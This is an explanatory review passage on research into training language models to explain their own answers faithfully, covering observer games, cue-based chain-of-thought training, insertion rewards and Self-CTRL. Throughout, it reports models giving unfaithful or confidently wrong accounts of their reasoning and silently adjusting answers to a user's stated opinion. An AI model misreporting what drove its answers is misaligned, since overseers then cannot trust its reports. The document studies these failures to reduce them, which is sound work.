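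The method failed on explanations of computer code. The classifier recovered the verified facts with 98.6% accuracy, but the written explanations were about other programs. In a follow-up, GPT-2 correctly gave the running time of a function that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest element, which grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to the length. About 18% of the explanations gave the right category of running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three categories.

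Ananthula and Kumarappan raised the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 without improving the explanations. They conclude that a loss on activations cannot control which words the model writes. But they had deliberately paired the code in the training data with mismatched explanations, so the text loss rewarded the model for writing about something else. The experiment shows that a model's activations can contain the right information while its explanation is wrong, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with explanations that match the code.

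### Giving the explaining model the important words

A model might write better explanations if it were given the input words that mattered for the answer. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes G-TEx, a system that takes the words, pairs of words or longer phrases an attribution method has marked as important and passes them to T5 through a graph network, which represents the connections between them. If the label depended on "sleeping", for example, the attribution method should mark that word.

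On e-SNLI, the researchers compared the models' explanations with human ones using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.448, and the best version of G-TEx scored 0.469. Adding the marked text to the prompt scored 0.455 to 0.466, so the graph network contributed little to this score.

The improvement is in similarity to human explanations, which the usual loss already rewards. G-TEx changes T5's input but still trains it on the human text. In the guitar example, T5 would receive the word "sleeping", but its loss would still be lower if it wrote about the guitar.

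### A game between an explainer and an observer

Hase and colleagues tried in 2020 to train explanations for their effect on an observer. Their explainer was a T5 model that answers and explains, and the observer was another T5 model that had to predict the explainer's answer. The two trained together. If q is the observer's probability, ŷ the explainer's answer and e its explanation, the extra loss for one item is

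L_game = −[α log q(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log q(ŷ | e)].

The first term rewards explanations that help the observer predict the answer from both the input and the explanation. The second penalizes explanations that give away the answer by themselves, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers added this game loss to the usual losses for answers and explanations, so the explainer still learned to imitate human text. The game loss applied only to the explainer's explanations and did not train it to change its answers to suit the observer.

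An explanation is a series of discrete word choices, so the observer's loss cannot pass directly back through it to the explainer. Hase and colleagues got around this by treating the choices as if they were continuous when calculating how to change the weights. The table shows LAS, their measure of how much the explanations help an observer after adjusting for leakage, along with BLEU. MT-RE models explain without seeing their answer, and MT-RA models explain the answer they gave:

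| Design and dataset | LAS without the game | LAS with the game | BLEU without the game | BLEU with the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | 19.54 | 16.74 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | 19.41 | 16.61 |
| MT-RE, CoS-E | −7.07 | −6.32 | 6.33 | 4.44 |
| MT-RA, CoS-E | −1.31 | 3.08 | 5.43 | 4.43 |

Only the change for MT-RE on SNLI was statistically significant, and those explanations still misled the observer on balance. This gain is also smaller than the differences between training runs of the same design without the game. The clearest effect was on leakage, where the share of MT-RA explanations on CoS-E that revealed the answer fell from 85.58% to 75.21%.

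Hase and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using the observer's probabilities as the reward. They warn that this training was unstable. It lowered the LAS of both MT-RA models, to −0.61 on SNLI and −9.15 on CoS-E.

The game's training objective is close to LAS, so measuring LAS favored finding an improvement. The weak results may be due to the small models or the unstable training rather than the idea itself. Later researchers tried the idea again with much larger models.

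### Explanations built from the model's own behavior

Human explanations are a poor target because the people who wrote them didn't know what a model would respond to. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka measured what the model responded to in each item and turned the result into an explanation. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

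They replaced each word w with a blank and calculated

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w),

where ŷ is the model's own answer. The word with the largest drop became the basis of three kinds of explanation. Suppose the model judges "I hate waking up early" to be negative, and "hate" matters most. It then learns to name the word "hate", to repeat the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or to change the sentence to "I love waking up early".

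For the model that relies on "sleeping", this procedure should produce the explanation "sleeping". The loss still rewards imitation, but now it favors the faithful explanation over the one about the guitar. Unlike the human explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E, these explanations also explain the answers the model gave, including wrong ones.

To score an explanation, the researchers made the edit it implied and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, before and after training the larger model. Sentiment140 contains social media posts to classify as positive or negative, and AGNews contains news headlines to sort by topic:

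| Kind of explanation | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blanks out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Changes the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models. Training on correct labels alone usually had little effect or lowered the scores, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered. This directly supports the diagnosis, because the researchers kept ordinary supervised training and changed only what the models imitated.

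The scores are still low, partly because a single word often isn't enough to change an answer. On Sentiment140, even the explanations constructed for training passed only 30.4% of the time when they named or blanked out a word. When they replaced a word, they passed 43.5% of the time, less than the 59.5% the model reached after training. The model may have learned to choose better replacements, or the training may have made its answers easier to change. Measuring how often editing a random word changes the answer, before and after training, would help distinguish these possibilities.

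The improvements carried over to some tests outside the training. A model that had learned only to name the important word also got better at blanking it out or replacing it. Training it to name words in Sentiment140 raised its scores by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews. It chose different words for each task, often "hate" or "not" for sentiment and names like "Iraq" or "Google" for news, so it wasn't repeating a fixed list. For the other two kinds of explanation, training on one task did not reliably help on another.

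*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce its training targets. These methods identified what particular features represent, how activations affect each other and how much each input token influences the output. The models learned to describe these findings in words. After training on tens of thousands of examples, they could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent.

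A model generally learned to explain its own computation better than another model did, even a considerably more capable one. This suggests that the model used information about itself that the other lacked. But the training targets are only as accurate as the methods that produced them. Also, most of the questions concern parts of the network, and only the one about input tokens comes close to addressing why the model gave an answer.

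### Training models to report what changed their answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, returned to training with an observer, using models with up to 235 billion parameters. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, mostly on questions with planted cues:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion about the answer, and run the model with and without the cue.
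2. An observer model reads the reasoning and answer from the run with the cue, then predicts what the model answers without it.
3. If the observer is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the unsuccessful reasoning less probable.

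The method isn't meant to stop the model from relying on cues. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion but justified its "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer yes but would adjust its answer to match her view.

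The main measure combines two rates. Recall is the share of cases where the cue changed the answer and the observer detected this. The false alarm rate is the share of the other cases where the observer wrongly blamed the cue. The score is

G-mean = √[recall × (1 − false alarm rate)].

A model whose reasoning always blames the cue will score close to 0, and so will one whose reasoning never does.

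Training raised the G-mean for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. An observer that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from the reasoning. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best prompt scored 25 points below training.

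Hase and Potts tested the training on cues and datasets that the models had not seen. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% on unfamiliar cues. A smaller model trained on general exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.

The method helped much less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question marking one choice as incorrect. For the largest Qwen3 model, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Hase and Potts call this a failure to generalize, but their description of the experiment suggests that they also trained with the second kind of cue. If so, the method failed even on a kind of cue used in training. They suggest that the negative wording may be the cause, since language models often handle negation badly.

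They also trained gpt-oss-120b separately on related questions with no planted cue, such as ones that replaced "most" with "least". The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning, and on general exam questions there was no gain. Neither kind of training improved results on the other kind of question. A model can therefore learn to report planted cues very well without becoming much better at explaining itself in general.

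*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, by Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, turns the word insertion tests into a reward for explanations written after the answer. In their illustration, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the new explanation should mention that word. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is

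r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

A model therefore loses the reward if its explanation leaves out an inserted word that influenced its answer or mentions one that made no difference. The researchers used equal numbers of items with influential and non-influential insertions, so a model that always mentioned the inserted word would earn the reward only half the time.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. They measured the correlation between I and M, which was near zero before training. For random words, it rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For added opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose to 0.664 and 0.607. The correlation was as high as 0.691 on datasets the models had not trained on.

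The results for added opinions need checking because the paper reports the same figures, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, for another experiment, in which the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. At least some of these figures may be copying errors.

Training the models to answer yes or no about whether an inserted word had an effect raised the correlation between their answers and the truth from near zero to above 0.5 for random words. But it did not teach them to mention the influence in their explanations, where they often wrote that the word had no effect.

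Training on one kind of insertion had little effect on the other. Llama trained only on random words had a correlation of 0.178 for opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer either way. Even a high correlation shows only that the model mentions the right insertions, and the rest of the explanation could still be made up.

### Explaining unexpected behavior after training

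Karvonen and colleagues ran a much harder test in August 2026. They trained models on reports of investigations into unexpected behavior. In each investigation, an AI system had edited the prompt and measured how often the behavior changed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,780 reports and a 397-billion-parameter one on 33,922.

Each report describes the behavior, its likely causes with the experiments that support them, and the explanations that the experiments ruled out. For the computer function with "max" and "min", the experiments supported the pair of parameter names as the cause and ruled out the surrounding code, among other explanations. These targets are based on experiments with the model's own behavior, so they should be much better than human guesses. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the reports to be partly wrong or incomplete.

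Even so, the trained explanations helped only the weaker observers and misled the stronger ones with confident but often wrong claims. Training therefore led to a new form of the original problem, because a model can imitate the style of an experimental report without getting the result right.

The researchers also tested the models on questions with planted hints, which had not been part of their training. After each answer, they asked the model to explain it and checked whether the explanation cited the hint only when the hint had affected the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% scored by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that read the same conversation. The smaller model did not improve. When the hint was a user's opinion about a personal conflict, it cited the hint in 84% of cases where the hint had affected the answer and 82% of cases where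 it had not.

Another version of the smaller model was trained to predict whether a given edit would change its behavior. On the same conflicts, it predicted that the opinion had mattered in 82% of the cases where it had and only 9% of the cases where it had not. It was less accurate on exam questions with hints, where the corresponding figures were 83% and 53%. The version trained on reports had fewer training examples and a harder task, so the comparison isn't exact. But the result agrees with Cheah and colleagues' finding that judging whether something had an influence is different from explaining it.

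On held-out investigations, the models trained on yes-or-no questions did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no access to their activations. The trained models may therefore have learned general patterns in their own behavior that an outside reader could also infer. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for a model trained on itself, using the same two 8-billion-parameter models on a narrower task with hints. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage and suggest that it may be fragile, or that it needs more training data to appear on their more varied task.

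### Changing the behavior instead of the explanation

A plausible explanation can also become faithful if the model's behavior changes to match it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model describe how it handles a type of request and, separately, respond to particular requests of that type. They tried changing the description to fit the responses and changing the responses to fit the description, both with reinforcement learning.

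The first test of changes to the description used an artificial task with a known answer. A model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. It was then trained to state these probabilities, with a higher reward when they fitted the flips it generated. For ten coins left out of this second stage of training, the R² between the stated probabilities and the flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62. The model had therefore learned to report something about its own behavior, although its training had included the true probabilities for only half of the coins.

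In a more realistic test, models stated rules for when they would refuse a request. When the rules were trained to fit the responses, another model's accuracy at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. Training the responses to fit the rules reduced failures on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

A rule can match a model's behavior without being the reason for it. For example, a model might generate the explanation that it refuses requests that encourage discrimination, when a few words that usually appear in those requests actually trigger the refusal. The rule would then wrongly predict a refusal when a request encourages discrimination without using those words.

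### Costs in accuracy and readability

Training models to explain themselves can make their answers worse. When Doi and colleagues trained their larger model to name the important word, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews, but rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on Sentiment140. The SNLI and AGNews results don't support the paper's claim that accuracy did not drop significantly. Hase and Potts found a loss of only 1 or 2 points, and they think also rewarding correct answers could prevent it. Cheah and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the original tasks.

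The explanations may also become less useful to read. The one-word explanation "sleeping" identifies what mattered but not how the model used it, and full sentences were originally preferred because they can explain how. Cheah and colleagues' models wrote shorter explanations after training, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the wrong word, but they may leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers did not ask people how plausible or helpful the explanations were.

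Reasoning can become more faithful without changing much in length. In Hase and Potts's experiments, reinforcement learning without rewriting increased the average length of the reasoning from 137 to 187 words. Having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning kept the average at 133 words and led to better results on unfamiliar cues.

Training also changes the model that the explanations are about. Cheah and colleagues determined before training which insertions mattered and did not check again as the model changed. They warn that part of their improvement could come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old measurements rather than from better explanations. In their yes-or-no experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by penalizing the model for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. The model's behavior stayed nearly the same, but its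 predictions about itself did not improve.
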